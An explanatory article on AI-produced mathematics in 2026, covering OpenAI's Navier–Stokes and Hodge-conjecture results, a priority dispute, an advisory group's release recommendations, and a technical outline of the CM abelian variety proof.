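In July OpenAI used its new public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines that cannot be disconnected by removing a single line, one can choose loops that together cover every line exactly twice. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI instructed the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents and to keep going for at least eight hours. The proof was short and mostly combined methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected that more problems considered difficult would turn out to have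 easy solutions of this kind.

### The August meeting

In early August about 40 people, including leading mathematicians, met for a day at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) describes the meeting and quotes six participants. The newspaper discloses that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. The organisers included Jacob Tsimerman and Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI. Tsimerman had announced in July, while accepting one of the highest prizes in mathematics, that he would join the company to work on AI safety.

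The organisers asked what research and education should look like once AI is "robustly superhuman" at research mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much reason to keep human experts. Litt thought this unlikely but wanted mathematicians to prepare for it. Bubeck said participants also discussed futures in which hundreds of people work on one problem with AI's help, or mathematicians select from AI discoveries as museum curators do.

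The Washington Post mentions no joint request to OpenAI about how to publish results. Tsimerman said that mathematicians did not agree on what they wanted and that the meeting was meant to start a dialogue. One participant, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who had helped write a human version of the unit-distance proof, complained that AI models explain the easy steps at length and rush through the hard ones. Another, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, objected that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature. Kra had also helped organise the Leiden Declaration, an open letter published in June that urged researchers who use AI to verify their results and cite earlier work properly. More than 3,000 mathematicians signed it.

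### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute's problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in finite time (a blowup). The official formulation has four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. A and B state that the flow always stays smooth when no external force acts on the fluid. C and D state that the flow can break down, and they allow a smooth external force.

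OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the work. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, including the Hodge conjecture, and on some easier problems. One of the easier problems was the blowup question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved the version without an external force in about 50 hours.

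OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a proof of versions C and D of the problem. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and check a version of the proof in Lean. The company published the original proof and the Lean version on 8 September.

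The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the units of text that language models process. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the cost at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. The South African broadcaster eNCA (2026) reported that Bubeck put the cost at roughly 1,000 times what the company had spent on earlier mathematical results.

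With the viscosity set to 1, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)\,u = -\nabla p + \Delta u + f, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure and $f$ the external force. The term $\Delta u$ comes from viscosity, and the second equation means that the fluid does not compress. Any smooth incompressible flow satisfies the first equation for some force, because one can choose $u$ and $p$ freely and let $f$ be whatever is left over. It is therefore easy to write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite at time 1, but the force usually becomes infinite too. To prove version C, one must find a flow for which the individual terms become infinite but cancel so precisely that $f$ stays smooth.

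In OpenAI's solution, a fluid at rest develops a vortex that narrows and speeds up. Lei and Ren (2026) give the rates in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. If $s = 1-t$ is the time left before the blowup, the width of the vortex core shrinks like $s^{1/2}$ and its length like $s^{(1-\delta)/2}$, while the speed grows like $s^{-(1+\delta)/2}$, where $0 < \delta < 1/200$. The length shrinks more slowly than the width, so the core becomes increasingly threadlike. Its kinetic energy is roughly the square of the speed times the volume, which is $s^{(1-3\delta)/2}$. This tends to zero, so the speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite.

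The vortex alone would still need a singular force in a shell around the core, so the proof adds rapid oscillations there. On average, the momentum they carry cancels the singular part of the force. The oscillations create smaller errors, which further corrections reduce until the remaining force and all its derivatives tend to zero at the singularity. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) presents this stage of the argument.

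### What the force changes

Most specialists had hoped for a blowup without any external force. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considered the Clay problem settled but the main problem about the equations still open. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a force.

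However, the force can be made smaller than any chosen bound. Lei and Ren do this by restarting the flow shortly before the blowup and rescaling it, though the fluid is then already moving at the start. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) show in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* that every smooth solution has a blowup solution near it with the same initial velocity. They make the given flow vanish in a small region and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution there. So forces that lead to a blowup are common in a weak mathematical sense, but each one still contains a carefully designed disturbance.

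Few mathematicians doubted the proof, largely because of the Lean version, but they found the 166-page manuscript hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. Some of that rewriting was done within three months. After a two-part exposition of the original argument, Lei and Ren published their simplified proof on 27 November. It removes several stages of the construction and replaces the long series of corrections with a single fixed-point problem at each range of scales.

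Lei and Ren also cite Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who announced a blowup from smooth initial data with no force. In the solution they announced, the flow repeats itself at ever smaller scales. This would answer the question that Silvestre had called open in September. OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the Clay prize for its own result.

### The priority dispute

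A rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster had prompted OpenAI's effort in September. The two had been building on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing blowups with an external force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Each solution's force was smooth, but the combined force was not. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), the combined force in their result for the Euler equations had one continuous derivative and not quite half of another.

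Alpöge and Buckmaster used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to make the force for the Euler equations completely smooth. They had a Lean proof by 22 August and wanted more time to write a readable paper. But they released their results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours ahead of OpenAI, because they had learned that the company had heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers and called one "AI slop".

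Buckmaster complained partly that OpenAI had raced the pair because of a rumour. OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted its effort and that it later realised the rumour was about them. The more serious suspicion was that the company had known how they were approaching the problem. Buckmaster told NPR that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence for this, and that the ones who knew might have been the AI agents. The use of a force makes the suspicion understandable, since Martínez-Zoroa told Howlett that most other groups were working on the problem without one.

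OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also pointed out that the proofs differ considerably and that its own Euler result needs no force.

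OpenAI's account contains another possible explanation for the choice of a forced flow. The company had assigned versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. They could therefore have found the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa without knowing what Alpöge and Buckmaster were doing. Buckmaster's evidence does not rule this out, but OpenAI's caveat about training data means some indirect influence is possible.

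The two sides also disagree about their conversations before publication. OpenAI says it believed at the time that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, and that it offered to release the results together and recognise the pair's priority. NPR reports that, according to Buckmaster, the company offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who worked for its competitor. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the pair were the first to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force.

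Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a statement on 11 September criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. On 21 September, OpenAI announced an independent advisory group to help it review and share new results. The group would have no say in how fast the company pursued those results.

### The September reports

Around 10 September, OpenAI told The New York Times that it had made substantial progress on a second Millennium Prize Problem in the previous five days and was considering how to publish it responsibly, as AI寒武纪 relayed the following day. In that account, OpenAI did not name the problem.

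The reports about the Hodge conjecture drew on rumours. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *突发！OpenAI又拿下一个千禧年难题* (2026), a post on X said that OpenAI had almost finished verifying a result on the conjecture. Both Chinese outlets also repeated a rumour that Anthropic was close to proving the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem about elliptic curves. They speculated that AI might solve three of the prize problems within a month.

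On 17 September The Information published a newsletter by Palazzolo, *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, and listed the Hodge conjecture among its topics. The headline went further than the "substantial progress" that OpenAI had reportedly confirmed a week earlier.

Some of the speculation was about a counterexample. 新智元 wrote that earlier research leaned towards the conjecture being false and that AI's computing power was well suited to finding a single counterexample, but it did not report that OpenAI had found one. The guess had some basis, since the earlier unit-distance and Navier–Stokes proofs both constructed an example of something that many mathematicians had thought impossible.

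But a counterexample to the Hodge conjecture would require both a construction and a proof that no combination of subvarieties, however complicated, has the given Hodge class. Markman's theorem on fourfolds had also recently strengthened the case for the conjecture.

### What appeared in October

The October release contained a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties and no counterexample. The proof covers Hodge classes of every degree, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the methods in the release. By Milne's theorem, it also implies the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields. In November, *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (2026) cited both statements as proved.

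This was substantial progress, as OpenAI had promised, but it left the full conjecture open, so the talk that a second prize problem had been solved was wrong. OpenAI may not have been referring to the Hodge conjecture when it spoke to The New York Times, since the October release also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is another Millennium Prize Problem.

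OpenAI may also have believed in September that it had proved more than it had. It later withdrew three manuscripts with claimed proofs of other cases of the Hodge conjecture. One, dated 18 September, was about Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds. Its result would have settled the question for Weil classes on all sixfolds, by Schoen's trick. The other two, dated 3 and 4 October, were about K3 surfaces, a class of two-dimensional varieties.

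Lekili and Sheridan (2026) explain in *Rigidity, flexibility, and a sign error* that all three manuscripts failed at the same step. The manuscripts used mirror symmetry, which turns the search for algebraic cycles on one space into a search for Lagrangians, which are certain surfaces, possibly of higher dimension, in another space. A Lagrangian may cross itself, but crossings of degree 2 can make it unusable. The manuscripts relied on a 2013 theorem to remove all crossings of even degree. That theorem uses the opposite of the usual sign convention, and when it is read correctly, the construction always leaves a crossing of degree 2. Lekili and Sheridan still think the approach is worth pursuing. According to *What the Machine Invented*, the proof for CM abelian varieties does not cite the withdrawn eightfold manuscript.

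## How OpenAI produced and published the proof

OpenAI published the Hodge proof as part of the October release, not as a separate paper or a later addition. 新智元's *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* (2026) went online at 9:35 a.m. on 7 October in China (still 6 October in California), and its keywords already included Hodge and Abel.

OpenAI did not publicize this proof separately. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is about the whole collection and names no theorems. Readers had to find the results in a repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. No journal had reviewed the manuscripts.

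The repository has a folder for each manuscript, named with its title and date. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, is dated 23 September, and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis 30 September. One of the Hodge manuscripts that OpenAI later withdrew is dated 18 September, so the company held some results for at least 18 days before releasing them. The model had been in training only since 28 August, so the proof for CM abelian varieties was at most 39 days old when it appeared.

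### What the release contained

OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 result families, each made up of one open problem and the manuscripts that bear on it. Family 102, for instance, contains the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to an optimisation problem. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, the family also contains direct proofs of two of the conjecture's best-known consequences.

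The families vary greatly in importance. One proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours. Another is about completing a certain shape of six squares within 21 moves in a generalised game of noughts and crosses. Leech and colleagues counted 78 families (21%) whose main result is a counterexample. Most of the others prove a general statement, as the Hodge result does.

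News reports gave different totals, mostly because they counted different things. 新智元's headline says that OpenAI solved 722 problems, but 722 is the number of manuscripts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, while Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports progress on 372 problems. In both articles, 372 is the number of families.

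The collection also changed after its release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, which would leave 719 if it added none. But a manuscript on elliptic curves that was in the repository by 10 October is dated 7 October, so OpenAI either added it after the release or gave it a new date when revising it. The family numbers run to at least 376 but don't establish the total, because the lists for computer science and combinatorics each skip one number in an otherwise unbroken sequence. OpenAI probably merged or removed some families after numbering them.

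### The success rate

OpenAI said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each family corresponds to one of these problems, the success rate is

$$\frac{372}{4000} \approx 9.3\%.$$

This counts partial results as successes. The problems that OpenAI described as fully solved number about 234, or 5.9% of those it posed.

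The rate's denominator is the number of problems OpenAI posed, not the number of attempts, so a problem the model solved on its first try would count the same as one it solved on its twentieth. The rate also depends on how OpenAI chose and worded the problems. For example, the theorem on CM abelian varieties is a partial result if OpenAI asked the model to prove the Hodge conjecture, but a full solution if it asked only about CM abelian varieties.

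Other lists of problems give different rates. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI claimed results in the release on 90 of 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, and it would be higher if OpenAI never posed some of the 500. They also point out that OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45%. A longer list with harder problems could explain the drop even if the model had not become worse. The number of results grew quickly. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and 15 days later the company released results on 372.

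OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot that can spend a long time on one question. This is an average over results, so it seems to leave out the problems that produced none. If the model used that much computing on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be equivalent to 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or about 32 hours for every published result.

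Even so, the cost was low. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1–20 million tokens and costs $100–1,000. At those prices, 4,000 three-hour attempts would cost $400,000 to $4 million, less than the $6–10 million that NPR estimated for the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

### How the model worked

OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, a language model that works through a task on its own over many steps, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Slashdot reports the claim as "almost all" of the results.

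The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, had come from thousands of cooperating agents. By the estimate above, it took 6,500 to 130,000 times as many tokens as an average result in the October release.

Some agents probably had access to the model's earlier results in addition to a single prompt. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, this proof depends on two other new manuscripts in the collection. Four manuscripts also cite the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

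The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was the main exception to the standard procedure. OpenAI stated in the repository's notes that this result did not come from the usual process, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. According to 新智元's account of the notes, the model solved most problems fully automatically, and OpenAI's researchers carefully reviewed the argument and edited it for readability only for the work on the zeros of the zeta function.

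For ten results, including the Unique Games Conjecture, OpenAI published the prompt and a summary of the model's reasoning. The company labelled the summaries "reasoning traces", a name Leech and colleagues call spurious because a trace would be the model's full working. A summary can show which approaches the model tried and in what order. It is much less useful for finding out whether the model took a step from an existing paper, because the summary may omit the source, whether a person or a model wrote it.

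The other 362 families have neither a prompt nor a summary. A prompt can contain anything from a bare statement of the problem to a detailed plan, so without it outsiders cannot tell how much of the strategy came from the model. For CM abelian varieties, the prompt might have mentioned André's theorem, which reduces the question to split Weil classes, or it might have left the model to find that theorem and decide to use it.

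### What this means for the Hodge proof

The Hodge proof came from the same unreleased model as the rest of the collection. It was not part of the work on the zeta function, so, according to 新智元, OpenAI's researchers did not review it closely or edit it for readability before publication. The proof had also not been formalized at that point.

The proof probably came from one agent and one prompt, like most of the other proofs. But in early September OpenAI had groups of agents work on the full Hodge conjecture before moving them to Navier–Stokes, and that work may have contributed to the proof.

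The Hodge proof may have taken much more or less time than the three-hour average, which covers 372 results. Some of those could have taken minutes and others days. Unless the Hodge proof is one of the ten results with a published summary, there is no public record of the model's failed approaches or the guidance it received.

### The advisory group

While preparing the release, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI had introduced itself on 21 September in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its nine members include Melanie Matchett Wood, who had attended OpenAI's August meeting, and the Fields Medal winners Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

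OpenAI had first approached some of the members about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they formed an independent group instead and invited the others to join, according to AGMAI's website. The members are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but they can't make decisions for these companies. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the large number of results it said its model had produced.

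Some mathematicians suspected that the group was less independent than it claimed. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, responded that only the nine members take part in their discussions, and that the institute provides their legal and technical support. He added that they had signed nothing limiting what they say publicly or whom they consult, beyond confidentiality requirements. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) quotes Wood saying the goal was to work for "the best interests of mathematics".

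AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, a week before OpenAI released the proof. The document opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The remaining recommendations are for companies that continue such testing.

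These recommendations depend on whether anyone understands the proof. By long-standing custom, mathematicians who publish a paper understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. If a mathematician can do this for an AI-generated proof, AGMAI wants that person to publish it in the usual way, by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. The quasi-Riemann proof, which OpenAI's researchers had reviewed, came closer to this standard than the Hodge proof did.

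The group wanted companies to do as much of the remaining work as their models allow before publishing a proof that nobody understands yet, even though the result might not meet the standard expected of mathematicians. It wanted them to have a model search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers where those ideas first appeared, even if the company's own model found them independently. It also wanted them to have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a readable introduction and precise statements.

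AGMAI also wanted enough information to judge each result as evidence about AI. A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solves most of the problems it tries or only a small fraction of them.

Mathematicians may already have made a similar request at the August meeting. 新智元 writes that participants urged OpenAI to publish proper papers instead of social media posts, and to give people time to digest and check the results. Its account is not entirely reliable. It also says OpenAI hinted at the meeting that its internal model had solved more than a hundred open problems, but the model behind the October release did not begin training until several weeks later.

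### How far OpenAI followed the advice

OpenAI said in its announcement that it had drawn on the group's advice and public recommendations. The table compares the main requests with what the company did.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI said it would continue |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | The company's own GitHub repository, with a search for alternatives under way |
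| Give the name of the model | Described only as an internal frontier model |
| Publish the prompt and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published for ten results |
| Give the time and estimated cost for every result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Give the number of failures and explain how the company chose the problems | About 4,000 problems posed; no explanation of the choice in the announcement |
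| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
| Improve citations and writing before publication | Further improvements promised for future releases |
| Pay for work on human understanding, with independent non-profits distributing the money | Workshops, conferences and special programmes promised, with details to follow |

OpenAI thus partly followed some of the technical advice. The number of problems posed is useful because without it, readers could not tell from the 372 results how often the model fails. But most of the requests were about individual results, and OpenAI responded mainly with averages and a small sample. A mathematician studying the Hodge proof would learn more from the prompt and failed attempts for that problem than from statistics about the whole collection.

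AGMAI wanted every manuscript to have a permanent identifier that other papers could cite, a record of all changes and, if possible, a place for comments. OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub with rules for revising and citing them, but it still controls the repository and decides what stays there. A stable version is especially important for the Hodge proof because a paper on the Tate conjecture had already cited its result in November.

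OpenAI and AGMAI disagreed outright on the group's first request. OpenAI argued that it had to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for those fields, and said that it was working towards a responsible release of the model. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's position. OpenAI could fairly say that it had followed other parts of AGMAI's advice. But AGMAI had written of testing on proprietary models, "we do not endorse this practice", so the fact that OpenAI consulted the group did not mean that the group approved of how the company had obtained the Hodge proof.

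## What the proof establishes and how it works

OpenAI's proof establishes the Hodge conjecture for every abelian variety with complex multiplication, in every dimension and degree. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), which pairs OpenAI's preprints with related papers by people, gives the manuscript's title as "The rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties". The early Chinese reports were therefore right about the class of varieties.

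### The theorem

Let $A$ be a complex abelian variety with complex multiplication, and let $Z^p(A)$ be the group of its algebraic cycles of codimension $p$. The theorem is that the map taking each cycle to its class,

$$Z^p(A)\otimes\mathbb{Q} \longrightarrow H^{2p}(A,\mathbb{Q})\cap H^{p,p}(A),$$

is surjective for every $p$. In plain words, every Hodge class on $A$ is a rational combination of classes of subvarieties. There is no condition on the dimension, the field of symmetries or the discriminant. A product of CM abelian varieties also has CM, so the theorem covers all products and powers.

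*Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (2026) defines an abelian variety as having CM if the Hodge structure on its degree 1 rational cohomology splits into one-dimensional pieces when coefficients are extended to a suitable number field. A CM variety of dimension $g$ that contains no smaller abelian variety corresponds to a CM field $E$ of degree $2g$ and a CM type, which is a choice of $g$ of the $2g$ embeddings of $E$ into the complex numbers, one from each conjugate pair. The chosen embeddings map the integers of $E$ to a lattice in $\mathbb{C}^g$, and dividing $\mathbb{C}^g$ by this lattice gives the variety. For $E=\mathbb{Q}(i)$, the result is the elliptic curve with $\tau=i$.

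These data determine the variety only up to isogeny (a surjective homomorphism with finite kernel). That is enough here, because isogenous varieties have the same rational cohomology and rational classes of cycles.

*What the Machine Invented* gives the most detailed public account of the proof. It is based on AI readings of the manuscripts and describes the main steps but not every intermediate argument. According to the survey, the repository lists the theorem as one of two results that OpenAI produced outside its fixed computation procedure. Readers therefore cannot assume that OpenAI obtained it with a single prompt and three hours of computing, as it did for a typical result in the release.

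### Hodge classes as tables of signs

On a CM abelian variety, one can find all the Hodge classes by bookkeeping with plus and minus signs. Let $L$ be a CM field that is large enough to split the cohomology of degree 1 into lines and that has a full group $G$ of Galois symmetries. These symmetries are the field automorphisms of $L$. Fix a way of viewing $L$ inside the complex numbers, so that each line has type $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. A symmetry $g$ acts on the coefficients and moves each line $\ell$ to another line $g(\ell)$. Define

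$$v_\ell(g) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } g(\ell) \text{ has type } (1,0),\\ -1 & \text{if } g(\ell) \text{ has type } (0,1).\end{cases}$$

Complex conjugation swaps the two types, so composing $g$ with it reverses the sign. Functions with this property are called odd sign functions.

The product of $2p$ lines is a line in the cohomology of degree $2p$. Its image under $g$ has type $(k, 2p-k)$, where $k$ is the number of plus signs among $v_1(g),\dots,v_{2p}(g)$. A rational class stays the same when $g$ acts on its coefficients, so if it involves one product of lines, it involves all the images of that product. The product can therefore appear in a Hodge class exactly when

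$$v_1(g) + v_2(g) + \dots + v_{2p}(g) = 0 \quad\text{for every } g \in G.$$

This criterion goes back to Pohlmann's 1968 paper, which contained Mumford's example. The simplest relation, $v + (-v) = 0$, gives a class of degree 2, which comes from a divisor by Lefschetz's theorem. If the sign functions in a longer relation cancel in pairs, the class is a product of divisor classes. The difficult cases are the longer relations in which no smaller group of the sign functions cancels.

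### A sixfold made from three surfaces

Markman's results cover dimensions up to five, so new cases start in dimension six. The obvious candidates are Weil classes for an imaginary quadratic field $K$ on CM sixfolds, but some of these were already known to be algebraic. A CM variety usually has many divisor classes compatible with $K$, which can give different discriminants, and Markman's theorem applies if any of them gives discriminant $-1$.

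A clearer example is a product of three surfaces. Let

$$a = i\sqrt{3-\sqrt2}, \qquad b = i\sqrt{3+\sqrt2}.$$

The numbers $\pm a$ and $\pm b$ are the roots of $x^4+6x^2+7$. Let $E$ be the field generated by a root $\alpha$ of this polynomial. Its four embeddings send $\alpha$ to $a$, $-a$, $b$ and $-b$. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the CM surfaces for $E$ with types $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, -b\}$. The four numbers $\pm a \pm b$ are the roots of $x^4+12x^2+8$, and a root $\beta$ of this polynomial generates another CM field. Let $A_3$ be the surface for that field with type $\{a+b,\ a-b\}$. No two of the three surfaces are isogenous.

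Now choose lines $P$ on $A_1$ and $Q$ on $A_2$ where $\alpha$ acts as multiplication by $a$. On $A_3$, choose lines $R$ and $S$ where $\beta$ acts as multiplication by $a+b$ and $a-b$, respectively. The field $\mathbb{Q}(a,b)$ has eight symmetries. The table gives the signs for four of them, and composing these four with complex conjugation gives the other four, with all signs reversed.

| Line | $a\mapsto a,\ b\mapsto b$ | $a\mapsto a,\ b\mapsto -b$ | $a\mapsto b,\ b\mapsto a$ | $a\mapsto b,\ b\mapsto -a$ |
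|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | + | + | + | + |
| $Q$ | + | + | − | − |
| $R$ | + | + | + | − |
| $S$ | + | + | − | + |

In the last column, for instance, $a+b$ goes to $b-a$, which is not in the type of $A_3$, so $R$ has a minus sign. In every column the signs of $P$ and $Q$ have the same sum as those of $R$ and $S$, so

$$v_P + v_Q = v_R + v_S.$$

Replacing $R$ and $S$ by their complex conjugates $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ turns this into a relation with sum zero. The product of $P$, $Q$, $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ therefore belongs to a space of Hodge classes of degree 4 on the sixfold $A_1\times A_2\times A_3$. The product has four different images under the symmetries, so this space has dimension 4 over the rationals.

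These classes do not come from divisors, because two lines on this sixfold have opposite sign functions only if they are complex conjugates, and no two of the four lines are. They are also not Weil classes for an imaginary quadratic field, because the only quadratic subfields of the two CM fields, $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt2)$ and $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt7)$, are real. The theorem about powers in *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* doesn't apply either, since three non-isogenous surfaces cannot all appear in a power of one fourfold.

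Replacing $A_3$ by its square gives an eightfold on which the degree-4 field $E$ acts, and the classes become Weil classes for $E$. Markman had constructed sheaves in an example of the same dimension and degree but had not shown that they deform. OpenAI's theorem implies that the classes on the sixfold are algebraic.

### Reducing every class to four lines

The proof first reduces all Hodge classes on CM abelian varieties to classes with four lines, like the one above. The survey describes this reduction as a chain of swaps between two rows of a table of signs.

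Take any relation among $2p$ sign functions and write it as a table with one row for each line and one column for each pair of conjugate symmetries. Every column has $p$ plus signs and $p$ minus signs. Now exchange the entries of two rows in a single column. The two rows change, say from $v_1$ and $v_2$ to $v_3$ and $v_4$, but their sum does not:

$$v_1 + v_2 = v_3 + v_4.$$

In the example, exchanging the signs of $P$ and $Q$ in the last column gives the rows of $R$ and $S$. Repeated swaps of this kind can move all the plus signs into the top $p$ rows. The rows then cancel in pairs, and the corresponding class is a product of divisor classes.

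Each new row is also an odd sign function, and every odd sign function on $G$ is a CM type for the field $L$. Each swap therefore gives a Hodge class of degree 4 on a product of four CM abelian varieties, some of which may coincide. If these classes are all algebraic, their cycles act as maps on cohomology. Composing these maps takes the product of divisors back to the original class, which is therefore algebraic too.

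The auxiliary varieties may be unrelated to the one in the original problem, so the method suits all CM varieties at once but would be awkward for a single variety or dimension.

The reduction relies heavily on earlier work. *Hodge classes on abelian varieties* (Milne, 2022) gives short proofs of the theorem of Deligne and André that divisor classes and split Weil classes suffice. Hazama had shown in 2003 that it is enough to treat classes of degree 4 on certain CM abelian varieties.

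The same pattern appears in work on periods, which are integrals of differential forms over closed loops. A relation between four lines makes a product of two periods equal to a product of two others, up to an algebraic factor. In *Hodge cycles and quadratic relations between holomorphic periods on CM abelian varieties*, Gao and Ullmo (2025) proved that for any simple CM abelian variety $A$ there is another one, $B$, such that explicit relations of this kind generate all nontrivial Hodge relations between the holomorphic periods of $A\times B$. None of these results produced the missing cycles. According to the survey, OpenAI's manuscript presents its own version of the reduction as an incremental improvement on this earlier work.

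### From four lines to a surface

Settling a relation $v_1+v_2=v_3+v_4$ requires a cycle on a product of four CM varieties, which the manuscript gets from a surface. A short calculation shows why a surface is enough. If the two sides are zero for every symmetry, then $v_2=-v_1$ and $v_4=-v_3$, and the class comes from divisors. Otherwise some symmetry makes all four signs positive, and after applying it, the four lines come from holomorphic one-forms $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_4$ on the four varieties.

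Suppose that a projective surface $S$ has a map to each of these varieties. Together the maps send $S$ into the product, where its image has an algebraic class. One can find the part of this class that corresponds to the four chosen lines by computing

$$I = \int_S \theta_1\wedge\theta_2\wedge\bar\theta_3\wedge\bar\theta_4.$$

If $I$ is nonzero, so is that part. The symmetries of the four abelian varieties isolate it from the rest of the class while keeping it algebraic, and standard results on abelian varieties turn it into the required class of degree 4. Each choice of four lines gives a one-dimensional space, so one nonzero algebraic class is enough. A descent argument then passes from coefficients in $L$ to rational coefficients.

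In the example, $S$ would need maps to $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$. The product of a form from $A_1$ and a form from $A_2$ would also need a nonzero integral against the conjugate of the holomorphic two-form from $A_3$. An arbitrary surface in $A_1 \times A_2 \times A_3$ may not work, because the integral could be zero.

### Keeping the integral nonzero

The surfaces in the proof are compact quotients of the complex ball, the set of pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ with $|z_1|^2+|z_2|^2<1$. They come from a three-dimensional Hermitian space $V$ over a CM field. Under one real embedding, the Hermitian form has signature $(2,1)$, and its symmetries act on the ball. Under another, called the compact place, the form is definite. The symmetries that satisfy suitable integrality conditions form a discrete group, and the surface is the quotient of the ball by this group. The choice of conditions is called the level.

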